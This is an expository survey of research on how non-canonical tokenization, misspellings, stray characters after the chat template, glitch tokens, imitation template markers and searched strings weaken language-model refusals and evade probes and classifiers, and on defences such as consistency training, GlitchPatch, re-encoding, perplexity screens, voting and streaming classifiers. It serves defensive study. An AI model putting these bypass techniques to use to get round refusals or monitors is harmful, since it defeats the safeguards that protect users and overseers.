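In 39 percent of cases, the split made the continuation easier to predict. Among the splits that made it harder, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase. The largest effect, 4.02 nats, came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon.

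Nothing obvious distinguishes the sensitive positions from the others. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the effect of a split from seven features, including the token's rarity and length and where the cut fell within it. The sentence a split came from explained 18 percent of the variation on its own, and adding all seven features raised this to 21 percent.

They also made up to 20 splits one after another, in 50 random orders for each of sixteen sentences. The continuation became harder to predict as splits were added in every sentence, but at very different rates. In nine sentences, each further split tended to increase the difficulty more than the last, and in four it tended to increase it less. A rise common to all the sentences explained 36 percent of the variation, differences between sentences explained 43 percent, and the choice of splits explained the remaining 21 percent.

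Safety researchers can't assume that a chat model has the same weak points as its base model. In three model families, supervised fine-tuning changed which positions were sensitive, and the chat models kept about 10 to 44 percent of the base model's pattern.

### What happens to refusals

Wolf and colleagues tested refusal with 200 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and used another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to label the replies as safe or unsafe. OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe replies with canonical tokenization. It gave unsafe replies in 22.8 percent of attempts when random cuts added 21 to 40 tokens. An automated search for cuts that weaken refusal produced unsafe replies to 40.0 percent of requests.

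The result for random cuts is more surprising, because no one chose those cuts to cause harm. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of attempts and the other is a share of requests.

Both figures probably overstate real harm. When a person checked 56 replies that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe, 39 were harmful answers, 9 had strayed from the request, 7 were refusals and 1 was broken text. If the same proportion held throughout, the 40 percent would fall to about 28 percent. That sample was taken before Wolf and colleagues corrected two faults in their evaluation software, one of which had left the assistant's turn out of the chat template. Before the corrections, the figure for the cuts found by search was 56.5 percent. The missing turn may explain part of the difference, since Zhao and colleagues observed that models refuse less when the template's closing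 tokens are missing.

OLMo-2-7B also lost the most performance in Zheng and colleagues' comprehension tests, about 27 percent. Random cuts thus weaken both its refusals and its understanding, and these two results alone don't establish that refusal is more fragile. Better evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who used activations to measure refusal and understanding on the same requests.

### A signal that fails to appear

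Wolf and colleagues trained two probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations. The refusal probe separated harmful from harmless requests, and the topic probe sorted harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or malware. Both read the last layer at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. They trained the probes only on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 other harmful requests.

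| How the request was cut | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| Random, same depth as the searched cuts | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Searched | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35 percent of the time. Random cuts damaged both signals. Searched cuts of the same depth damaged the refusal signal much more, and the probe misclassified 68 percent of the harmful requests as harmless. They did no extra damage to the topic signal, where the results for random and searched cuts differed by only one request. The model could still represent what a request was about roughly as well as under any deep cut, but the signal that normally precedes a refusal was mostly gone. Mismatched generalization predicts this gap, which appeared here without any change to the text.

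How to repair the model depends on whether the parts that turn the signal into a refusal still work but receive too little of it, or whether the odd tokens have disrupted those parts too. Wolf and colleagues tested this on the 80 searched cuts that had led to unsafe replies. They computed a refusal direction from canonical prompts, using Arditi and colleagues' method, and added it to the activations from the end of the prompt onward. They left the request's tokens unchanged.

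Adding the refusal signal made the model refuse in 78.7 percent of these 80 cases and cut unsafe replies from 100 percent to 5 percent. Adding a random direction of the same size produced no refusals and left 92.5 percent of the replies unsafe. Because supplying the signal restored most of the refusals, the odd tokens must disrupt whatever normally produces the signal rather than the later steps that use it.

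The intervention shows that the model can still refuse while reading these tokens, but it is too indiscriminate to serve as a safeguard. In an earlier run, before the software was corrected, the same direction also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts.

The probes also leave open whether cutting the text differently kept the model from registering harm at all or interrupted the step from harm to refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness registers at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal a few tokens later. Wolf and colleagues read only the later position, and their harmful requests were also the ones the model normally refused. Probing the earlier position on the same requests would help show which happened.

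### Why training should retokenize the prompt and not the reply

An obvious remedy is to train the model on text split into tokens in many different ways. Steger and colleagues had already shown that this protects comprehension. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, and its accuracy fell about 30 points from 94 percent when they split the test questions at random. After fine-tuning on sufficiently varied splits, the drop was less than one point. They tested only question answering, not refusal.

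Wolf and colleagues asked which part of the training text to retokenize, the prompt or the reply, and proved that the choice matters. The proof starts from the fact that every token sequence spells exactly one text. The probability a model gives to a sequence *t* that spells the text *x* is therefore a product:

*P*(*t*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*t* | *x*)

The first factor is the probability of the text under all its tokenizations together, and the second is the share that goes to this particular one. The training loss is the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

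−log *P*(*t*) = −log *P*(*x*) − log *P*(*t* | *x*)

Suppose the correct reply is always "cat", but the training software encodes it as one token half the time and as "c" and "at" the other half. Even a model that predicts the text perfectly can't predict which version will come next. It does best by giving each version a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, on every reply. If the software always used the canonical token, the lowest possible loss would be zero.

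The same holds for any text and any random way of cutting it. Let *q*(*t* | *x*) be the probability that the software cuts *x* into *t*. Averaged over these random choices, the last term of the sum is the entropy of *q*,

*H*(*q*) = −Σ *q*(*t* | *x*) log *q*(*t* | *x*),

plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *q* and the model's own shares. Training can bring the divergence down to zero, by teaching the model to imitate the random cutting. It can't remove the entropy, which is a property of the software. Retokenizing the reply therefore raises the minimum loss by *H*(*q*) and rewards the model for writing oddly cut text.

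Retokenizing the prompt has neither effect. The software chooses the cut from the prompt's text alone, so the cut carries no information about the reply. If 70 percent of the replies to some question are "yes" and 30 percent are "no", those proportions hold for every way of cutting the question. A model that always predicts 70 and 30 percent reaches a loss of 0.61 nats, which is also the minimum for canonical prompts. In general, the minimum is the entropy of the reply given the prompt's text, however the software cuts it.

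By the same argument, the weakness can exist because canonical training tests the model's predictions for only one tokenization of each prompt. A model that predicts 70 percent for that tokenization and 5 percent for all the others reaches the same minimum loss as one that predicts 70 percent for all of them.

StochasTok, an earlier training method, retokenizes both prompts and replies. When Wolf and colleagues applied it at high intensity, 42 to 92 percent of the tokens their models wrote differed from the canonical tokenization. When they retokenized only the prompts and kept the replies canonical, the share stayed below 0.1 percent.

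### Training for consistent behaviour

Wolf and colleagues' method, consistency training, uses two copies of the model. The first stays frozen and receives each prompt in its canonical tokenization. The second receives the same prompt split into tokens in other ways, and is trained to behave as the frozen copy does. The method needs no labels for harm and no model answers, because the original model's behaviour on ordinary text serves as the standard.

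For each prompt, the frozen copy first writes a reply of up to 128 tokens. The software then draws eight random tokenizations of the prompt, which make it 3.6 times longer on average. For each tokenization *i*, it compares the two copies' predictions at every position *j* of the reply:

*dᵢ* = Σⱼ Σᵥ *pⱼ*(*v*) log [*pⱼ*(*v*) / *qᵢⱼ*(*v*)]

Here *p* is the frozen copy's probability for token *v* after the canonical prompt, and *q* is the trained copy's probability after tokenization *i*. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence again, added up over the reply. The loss for the prompt is

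*L* = (*d*₀ + *d*₍₁₎ + *d*₍₂₎) / 3

where *d*₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt and the other two terms are the largest of the eight random ones. The first term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour in place. Selecting the worst two saves computation but had no detectable effect on the result.

A second version measures how far apart the two copies' activations are, instead of comparing predictions. It does this at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, and needs no reply. Training used 700 steps and 5,600 prompts in both versions. About 28 percent of the prompts were harmful requests and the rest were everyday instructions. Wolf and colleagues then repeated the search for weak points separately against each trained model. They measured false refusals on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

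| OLMo-2-7B after | Unsafe replies, most likely wording | Unsafe replies, random sampling | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.0% | 45.8% | 6.5% |
| Imitating itself on canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok, low intensity | 20.5% | 33.6% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 6.2% | 23.5% |
| Consistency training, KL | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
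| Consistency training, activations | 3.8% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

The first column shows results when the most probable token is chosen at each step, and the second shows results when tokens are sampled in proportion to their probability. With the KL version, unsafe replies fell from 40 to 2 percent, while false refusals hardly changed. The activation version did about as well on average, but varied more between training runs, from 1 to 8 percent.

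Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts, with ready-made answers for harmless instructions and refusals for harmful ones, protected the model equally well. Its high rate of false refusals is uncertain, because two further runs gave 9.2 and 11.0 percent. The difference in general ability is more dependable. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 18.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the KL version.

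The probe results suggest that the training restored the refusal signal along its usual direction rather than adding a separate reason to refuse. Wolf and colleagues fitted a refusal probe before any training. Under searched cuts, this same probe recognized 31.7 percent of harmful requests before training, 92.1 percent in the KL model and 98.4 percent in the activation model.

### What the training needs

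The protection depended on having harmful requests in the training data. When trained only on harmless prompts, the KL version still gave unsafe replies to 31.5 percent of requests. This training removed about three quarters of the distance between the last-layer activations for retokenized and canonical versions of harmful requests, but the refusal probe recognized only 33.3 percent of the retokenized versions. Making the activations more similar overall did not restore the particular difference that refusal depends on.

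Adding the missing examples restored refusals, as expected if their absence had caused the failure. The examples contained no new information about what is harmful. OLMo-2-7B already refused these requests in their canonical form, and training only extended the refusals to other tokenizations. The proportion of harmful requests seems to matter little. When Wolf and colleagues varied it from 10 to 50 percent in the activation version, unsafe replies stayed between 1.5 and 3.5 percent. Leaving out harmless prompts led to excessive refusals, with a model trained only on harmful prompts refusing 46.5 percent of everyday instructions.

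The training also needed tokenizations that split the text finely. When the random tokenizations made prompts only 1.28 times longer, the KL version left 16.5 percent of replies unsafe, eight times the rate with finer splits. Using more tokenizations of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, training on the full set of harmful requests left 2.2 percent of sampled replies unsafe, compared with 20.6 percent when training used an eighth as many requests, each tokenized in eight times as many ways. The number of requests made little difference for a variant that matched activations along the reply as well as at the end of the prompt.

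Developers who fine-tune a finished chat model for their own purposes may make it more vulnerable to unusual tokenizations. Fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on ordinary instructions and answers, with prompts tokenized in the standard way, raised the rate of unsafe responses from 40 to 50 percent when tested with tokenizations found by search. When the prompts were deeply retokenized during the same training, the rate was 33 percent.

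### Transfer and lost accuracy

The KL version also worked on the other two models. Unsafe replies under cuts found by search fell from 32 to 0.5 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5 to 9.5 percent in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama, the protection partly extended to a different set of harmful requests, where unsafe replies under random sampling fell from 32.4 to 16.1 percent.

The results were mixed against attacks that change the text. The KL version made two of the three models more vulnerable to one kind of attack that adds text to the request, raising the unsafe rate in OLMo-2-7B from 65.5 to 81.6 percent, so training for one kind of unusual input can weaken a model against another. Matching activations at the end of the prompt lowered the unsafe rate for this attack in all three models, though it was still high in OLMo-2-7B, at 45.5 percent.

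A short round of training reduced real models' abilities. The proof that retokenized prompts leave the minimum loss unchanged doesn't rule this out. With the KL version, OLMo-2-7B lost 3 to 5 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. The smaller models lost more. In Llama, the KL version lowered the instruction-following score by 21.6 points and raised refusals of safe prompts from 6 to 19 percent. In Gemma, such refusals fell slightly.

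The activation version was the only one whose benefits transferred to added text in all three models, but it also did the most damage. Llama lost 29 points on the knowledge test, and Gemma lost 54 of its original 74.5 points on arithmetic. These models sometimes produced broken text, such as one token repeated over and over, and Wolf and colleagues excluded such replies from the unsafe counts. Extending the activation matching along the reply did less damage to both models, but Gemma was no longer protected against added text.

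### Spelling noise

Models seem to process unusual tokenizations as misspellings, so training on them might also help with real misspellings. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 harmful requests and tokenized the results as usual. Unsafe replies from the original OLMo-2-7B rose from zero to 19.5 percent. They stayed at zero after KL consistency training and reached 1.0 percent after activation consistency training, although neither method's training data included misspelled prompts.

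Harmful requests in the training data were essential here too. The model trained on harmless prompts alone gave unsafe replies to 26.5 percent of the misspelled requests, more than the original model did. It had become better at reading unusual tokens but not at refusing harmful requests that contained them, which would explain the increase.

Greater caution in general can't explain the improvement in the other two models. With eight characters replaced, the KL version refused everyday instructions no more often than the original model, though it refused safe but alarming questions 6.4 points more often. The method for detecting refusals looked for stock phrases at the start of the reply. In the misspelled condition, it missed 7 to 30.5 percent of refusals, depending on the model, so small differences of this kind are uncertain.

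### Small models and direct access to tokens

All three models are small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and much less capable than the best current ones. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models handle unusual tokenizations better, which could make them safer or less safe. A stronger model may extend its refusals to more kinds of input, or it may understand more requests that its refusals don't cover. Wolf and colleagues ran the probes and the steering experiment only on OLMo-2-7B. They trained three copies for each of the two main versions of their method but only one for most of the others, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

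Retokenization works as a deliberate attack only on open models and on services that accept token IDs in place of text. Misspelled text can also reach a model through a service that accepts only text, and after eight wrong characters OLMo-2-7B failed almost as often as it did after a deep random cut.

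## Misspellings, stray characters and barely trained tokens

Most unusual inputs differ from ordinary ones in their text as well as their tokens. For example, someone mistypes a word, a program adds a stray character, or a product name contains a token that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The model may then understand a dangerous request but fail to refuse it, fail both to understand and to refuse it, or refuse harmless text. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers need to measure the model's competence as well as count its refusals.

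### Ordinary misspellings

A typing error may break a familiar word into fragments or replace one token with another. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied the second kind of error in three small open models. When they swapped a letter for its neighbour on the keyboard, the activation at that token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Less than 15 percent of this effect remained ten tokens later.

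The models could mostly still interpret the text. Another model, used as a judge, rated the user's intent as preserved in 94.6 percent of the pairs of clean and misspelled prompts. Misspellings do reduce accuracy on harder tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models on simulated typing mistakes based on the keyboard layouts of several languages, and found noticeable losses in both large and small ones.

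There is less evidence on refusals. Llama-3.1-8B responded much as before to both harmless and malicious examples when the message had a few typing errors near the end. When every second word had a wrong letter, it answered a malicious request that it would otherwise have refused, but this is a single example. Wolf and colleagues provide better evidence that misspelling can weaken refusals. In their test of OLMo-2-7B, eight wrong characters raised the share of unsafe replies from zero to about a fifth. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) also found that slight changes to a prompt significantly altered the rate of unsafe replies in older open models such as Llama-2 and Vicuna.

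Misspellings also affect probes that flag malicious prompts. David and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, it caught 97.4 percent of malicious ones. About three typing errors per message, most of them near the end, lowered the share caught to 85.4 percent. The errors caused more missed attacks than false alarms.

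The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so they tried adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there. This text was processed on a separate branch of the computation, so it didn't affect the reply. The method reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Training the probe on misspelled examples still left a loss of 3.7 points. All these figures are optimistic, because the probe did much worse on prompt collections missing from its training data, even without typing errors.

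### A stray character after the prompt

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found by accident that one extra character can weaken refusals. In another experiment, a stray character had been mistakenly added after the chat template, just before the reply, and the model had started answering harmful requests. They then tested 14 open models, none newer than 2024, on 100 harmful requests each. The extra character made refusals less common in 11 of the models and nearly eliminated them in a few. It had little effect on the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models.

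Someone typing into a chat window can't normally cause this, because the software places their text inside the template, not after it, but a developer can cause it by making a small formatting error when assembling the template. Lin and colleagues point out that many open models came with poor documentation of the template used in training, which makes such errors more likely.

Their explanation is that the tokenizer usually merges common characters with the letters next to them, so this character seldom appears as its own token. When it does, the next token is often predictable. In 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed the lone character more than 95 percent of the time under five of six tokenizers. A model that has learned this pattern may begin its reply with a number and go on to write a list, and by then the reply is past the point where models usually refuse.

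Three of the nine smallest models behaved this way, beginning 82 to 98 percent of their replies with a number, which they had never done before. Others began their replies in different new ways, and the original Llama stopped refusing even though its first token stayed the same. The pattern in the training data therefore explains only some of the failures.

Mistral-7B's arithmetic got only slightly worse, so at least one affected model seems to have still understood its prompts. With certain other characters, though, the models often produced gibberish. The automatic count treated any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, so it could not distinguish gibberish from coherent harmful answers. A manual check of 80 replies agreed with the automatic labels on 74.

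Training can reduce this weakness. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary instructions and another on the same examples with the character added in front. When the character was present, the first copy failed to refuse 99 percent of the harmful requests, and the second failed to refuse 23 percent. Other characters still weakened the second copy's refusals.

The newest commercial model in the study was Claude 3.5, which also refused less often after some characters, so the study's rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Two informal reports describe a related oddity in Claude Opus 5. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model received a prompt that referred to text below it but ended there, and it invented the missing text. In Austin's Nerdy Things' *Claude Opus 5 dangling document effect* (2026), the model received the opening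 lines of a document header, and its reply continued from the middle of the last word. In both cases the model continued the user's text as a base model would. Base models seldom refuse, so refusals in this state are worth measuring, but neither report measured them.

### Why vocabularies contain barely trained tokens

Researchers call a token under-trained if it hardly ever occurred in the model's training data, and a glitch token if it causes strange behaviour. Some tokens are under-trained because byte-pair encoding keeps the shorter tokens from which it builds longer ones. In Land and Bartolo's example, the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome". The tokenizer turns the full name into a single token whenever it occurs, so the model almost never receives the fragment.

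The other main source of under-trained tokens is building the tokenizer and training the model on different text. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, compared with 49 and 67 in two versions of GPT-2. They confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for both steps.

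Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Training improves the embedding mainly when the token appears in the training data, so a token that never appears there gives the model almost no usable information. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-chat to repeat the string "Mediabestanden", and it produced "hello world".

### Finding them through their embeddings

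In 2024, Land and Bartolo developed two indicators for finding these tokens without access to the training data. The simpler one applies to models that use separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. It is the length of the reading embedding *e*:

‖*e*‖ = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₖ²)

Many training methods shrink all the weights slightly at every step. Regular updates counteract this for the embeddings of common tokens, but the embedding of a token absent from the training data drifts towards zero or stays at its small starting value. A short embedding therefore suggests that its token was barely trained.

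Other models use one embedding for both purposes. Every training step then lowers the probability of writing the tokens that would have been wrong, which pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, giving a reference *u*, and measured each token's cosine distance from it:

*C* = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

Suppose *u* is (3, 4). A token at (6, 8) points in the same direction as *u*, so its cosine distance from *u* is 0. A token at (4, −3) is at a right angle to *u*, so its distance is 1. The token at (6, 8) is more likely to be under-trained.

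They then tested the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 percent. In one OLMo model, this confirmed 175 tokens, while testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues instead look for the tokens that leave a model most uncertain about its output when asked to repeat them. Across ten models, an average of 980 of the first 2,000 tokens their method selected were glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method, which uses embedding length. The gap was widest for Llama-2-7B, at 532 to 186, while embedding length did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B. Embedding length remains a popular clue, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used it on an open OpenAI model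 in 2025, though a commenter cautioned that many other factors also affect embedding length.

### What they do to refusals

The largest reported effect on safety comes from Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, presented at USENIX Security. When they exploited glitch tokens, the models they tested gave unsafe replies at an average rate of 96.36 percent. Repairing the tokens' embeddings with a method called GlitchEdit reduced that rate to 2.87 percent. The same tokens also caused failures in other model families, commercial systems and moderation systems, so an input classifier may fail on the same string as the model it protects.

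To find the tokens, they built GlitchQuiz, which tests whether a model can repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. It flags many more tokens than Land and Bartolo's method. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead authors, applied the three tests to ten models and classified 12 to 20 percent of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. The models could repeat about 45 percent of those tokens but could not spell them or count their characters correctly. Such failures can have causes other than scarce training data, so "glitch token" and "under-trained token" are not interchangeable.

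The *GlitchPatch* experiments also showed a much smaller safety effect. The researchers wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and included a randomly chosen glitch token in every request.

| Model | Unsafe replies, no repair | After GlitchEdit | After GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
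| Average | 23.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The random choice of tokens probably explains much of the difference between 23.4 and 96.36 percent, though the models and prompts may have differed too. The 23.4 percent figure is more relevant to a developer worried about accidents. Qwen3.8-27B's result shows that the problem persists in a model from 2026.

There is no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, so the experiment can't show directly how much harm the tokens added. But GlitchPatch changes only the tokens and leaves the text as it was, so the drop from 23.4 to 6.1 percent must come from how the models process those tokens.

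Glitch tokens also damage understanding, mostly of the word they belong to. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when a space separated the two words. This repair raised average accuracy across five models from 45.2 to 67.8 percent on questions about such names, exact copying and code completion. Without the repair, three models still correctly answered 89.4 percent of questions about the ordinary words around a glitch token, and repairing the token did not improve that. If the token is incidental to a dangerous request, the model may still understand the request well enough to answer it.

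Glitch tokens can also affect harmless requests. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) list refusals among the known effects of these tokens, so someone asking about a product whose name contains one might get no answer. They don't report how often this happens.

### Repairing barely trained tokens

GlitchEdit replaces a bad embedding with a mixture of itself and the embeddings of nearby normal tokens. GlitchCleaner adds a small set of trained weights that switch on only when a glitch token is in the prompt. Fan and colleagues used a repetition test and measured a repair rate of 86.88 percent for GlitchCleaner. In the *GlitchPatch* experiments, which also required correct spelling and counting, the repair rates were 58.39 percent for GlitchEdit, 70.73 percent for GlitchCleaner and 85.10 percent for GlitchPatch.

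GlitchPatch replaces poorly learned tokens without changing the model. For each one, it searches in advance for other tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles well, then stores the best replacement in a table. The software checks this table after tokenizing each prompt. This carefully chosen retokenization strengthened refusals because it replaced a poorly learned token with familiar ones, whereas random retokenization weakened them in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

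Deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens does more harm than good. In the two models tested, this broke 6 to 10 percent of the normal tokens. For example, removing the rule for the fragment "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". GlitchPatch avoids this by replacing glitch tokens only when they appear in the tokenizer's final output. It can't help when no other tokens in the vocabulary can spell the text, which was true of 5 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Developers must also rebuild its replacement table whenever they change the model's weights or tokenizer.

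### Strings found by search

Researchers have also used automated searches to find strings that, when added to a dangerous request, make models less likely to refuse. Many of these strings look like nonsense because almost all possible strings do. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and only a minute fraction of them are readable. A search that scores strings only by their effect on the reply doesn't favor the readable ones.

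Searches can produce natural-looking strings by also favouring probable text or by using a language model to write the candidates. Each token is then a plausible continuation of the ones before it, so a filter for strange text has little to detect. Only a check on the meaning of the request or the reply can catch these strings.

### Restoring the usual tokens and characters

Developers can also alter or screen a prompt before it reaches the model. The mildest measure is canonical re-encoding, in which a service decodes the tokens it receives into text and tokenizes that text again. This removes every unusual tokenization of ordinary text, but it leaves misspellings, stray characters, glitch tokens and strings found by search, because they are part of the text itself. A service that also uses GlitchPatch has to re-encode before applying it, because re-encoding afterward would undo GlitchPatch's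 replacements.

Decoding submitted tokens to text and re-encoding them doesn't affect people who type their prompts, whatever their language or spelling, but it may cause trouble for programs that send tokens directly. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) points out that tokens and text don't always correspond one to one. Gemma 2, for example, has two tokens for the letter q, so decoding and re-encoding can change a legitimate sequence. Accepting only text avoids this problem but removes the direct token access that some developers need for fine-tuning. Neither measure protects an open model that someone runs on their own computer.

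Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The normalization form called NFC converts both to the single character and rarely causes problems. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, such as the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, with ordinary letters. Neither form corrects misspellings or merges a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter.

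Stronger normalization damages more legitimate text. NFKC turns x² into x2, which changes a formula, and it can alter text inside program code that has to match exactly. Some developers go further and delete invisible characters, but Persian uses one of these inside words and many emoji depend on another. Replacing lookalike letters across alphabets would garble Russian and Greek.

### Blocking reserved tokens

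If a user's message or a retrieved document contains the text of a chat template marker, the tokenizer may turn that text into the real control token. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) found this vulnerability in all 256 chat tokenizers it examined. The usual remedy is a setting that treats control tokens in messages as plain text, but 56.6 percent of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with the setting switched on. The setting covers only tokens that developers have labelled as special, and developers often don't label the markers for tool use and reasoning.

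Yang and colleagues instead use a second tokenizer for messages that cannot produce a control token from text. They tried 16,415 variations on the markers, including changes of case, spacing and Unicode form. With no defence, 27.3 percent produced a control token, compared with 5.1 percent under the usual setting and none under their method.

Text that only resembles a marker still gets past the defence. Models followed an instruction planted in the user's message 62.5 percent of the time when nothing set it apart, and 93.0 percent of the time when it came after an imitation marker, with or without the defence. The tests did not measure how often models refuse dangerous requests.

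This kind of blocking is most likely to hurt programmers who ask about chat templates or paste in logs that contain markers. On tasks such as copying, counting or removing markers, accuracy was 8.5 percent with no defence, 2.2 percent when a filter deleted the markers, and 59.9 percent with the second tokenizer, which passes them through as ordinary text. A service can therefore block control tokens without hurting these users, as long as it doesn't delete the text. A service that also normalizes Unicode should do so before it looks for markers, because normalization can turn a disguised marker into a real one.

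### Screening by perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ*, it is

PPL = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)]

where *P* is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. Suppose four tokens of an ordinary phrase had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Four tokens of nonsense with probabilities of 1/100, 1/1,000, 1/100 and 1/1,000 have a perplexity of about 316. A screen with a threshold of 100 would pass the phrase and block the nonsense.

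The screen removes long runs of nonsense, including many strings found by search, and some badly garbled text. It lets through natural-looking strings and dangerous requests in plain language. A short odd string can also pass because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt. If the four nonsense tokens come with 36 ordinary ones like those in the phrase, the prompt's perplexity is only about 4.5. Developers can score short stretches separately, but then a serial number or web address may cause the screen to block an innocent prompt.

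Perplexity depends on the scoring model's training data, so the screen is most likely to wrongly flag people whose kind of writing was rare in that data. A clear question in a less common language can score as high as nonsense, and so can unfamiliar program code or a log file. Poor spelling also raises the score, and more than 40 percent of real inputs contain typing or grammatical errors, according to a survey that David and colleagues cite. A threshold strict enough to catch misspelled dangerous requests would therefore block many harmless ones.

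### Voting over altered copies

Strings found by search often stop working when a few of their characters change. A service can defend against them by making several copies of a prompt, changing a few random characters in each, and running the model on all of them. If most of the replies are refusals, the service refuses; otherwise it returns one of the answers.

Suppose each altered copy of a dangerous prompt still gets past the model's refusal with probability *p*, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance that at least three succeed is

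10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 0.2, the vote fails about 6 percent of the time. If *p* is 0.6, it fails about 68 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting helps against strings that usually stop working when a few letters change, but it can backfire against strings that usually still work. Natural-looking requests tend to still work, because a few wrong letters hardly change their meaning. Voting also can't correct a stray character that faulty software adds after the template, since every copy would contain it.

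The random changes are misspellings, so they can weaken the refusals that the vote relies on. If each of five copies failed independently at the 19.5 percent rate that Wolf and colleagues measured for misspelled requests, the vote would let through about 5 percent of requests that OLMo-2-7B would otherwise have refused. Copies of the same request probably tend to fail together, which would raise that share.

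Voting across altered copies of a prompt makes replies slower and less accurate for harmless users. Five copies need about five times the computation, and the user must wait until enough replies exist to count the votes. One changed character can break a program or alter a number, and text that already contains many errors may become unreadable. Accuracy would suffer more in some languages than in others, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* found that models handle unfamiliar tokens better in some languages even when the text is correct. Voting is safest with a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably when the text is noisy, such as one that has had consistency training on retokenized prompts.

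## Checking a reply while it is written or after it is finished

When a dangerous request gets past both the input classifier and the model's own refusal, an output classifier may still stop the answer. The amount of text the user sees first depends on whether the classifier checks the finished reply (a late check) or scores the text so far after each new token (a streaming classifier).

### Why whole-reply classifiers do badly on partial replies

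The simplest way to make a streaming classifier is to take one trained on finished replies and rerun it whenever new tokens arrive. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with four classifiers, and all four became less accurate. The largest, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, correctly passed 93 percent of harmless replies when it read them whole but only 63 percent when it read them piece by piece. The share of harmful replies it caught rose from 92 percent when it read them whole to 98 percent when it read them piece by piece.

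A streaming classifier can make mistakes because half-finished replies look unlike anything in its training data. It also checks each reply hundreds of times, and one false alarm is enough to stop a harmless reply. If each of 900 checks on a harmless reply had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the classifier would stop 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 8.6 percent, of harmless replies. Neighbouring checks tend to give the same result, so the real rate would be lower, but developers still have to guard against isolated errors.

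Most classifiers that check a reply while it is being written require confirmation before they flag it. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, flags a reply only after two unsafe verdicts in a row (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). HaloGuard 2.0, built by Lenin and colleagues, requires either two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 or a single score of at least 0.975. It accepts a single score because a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never stop a harmful answer of one or two words.

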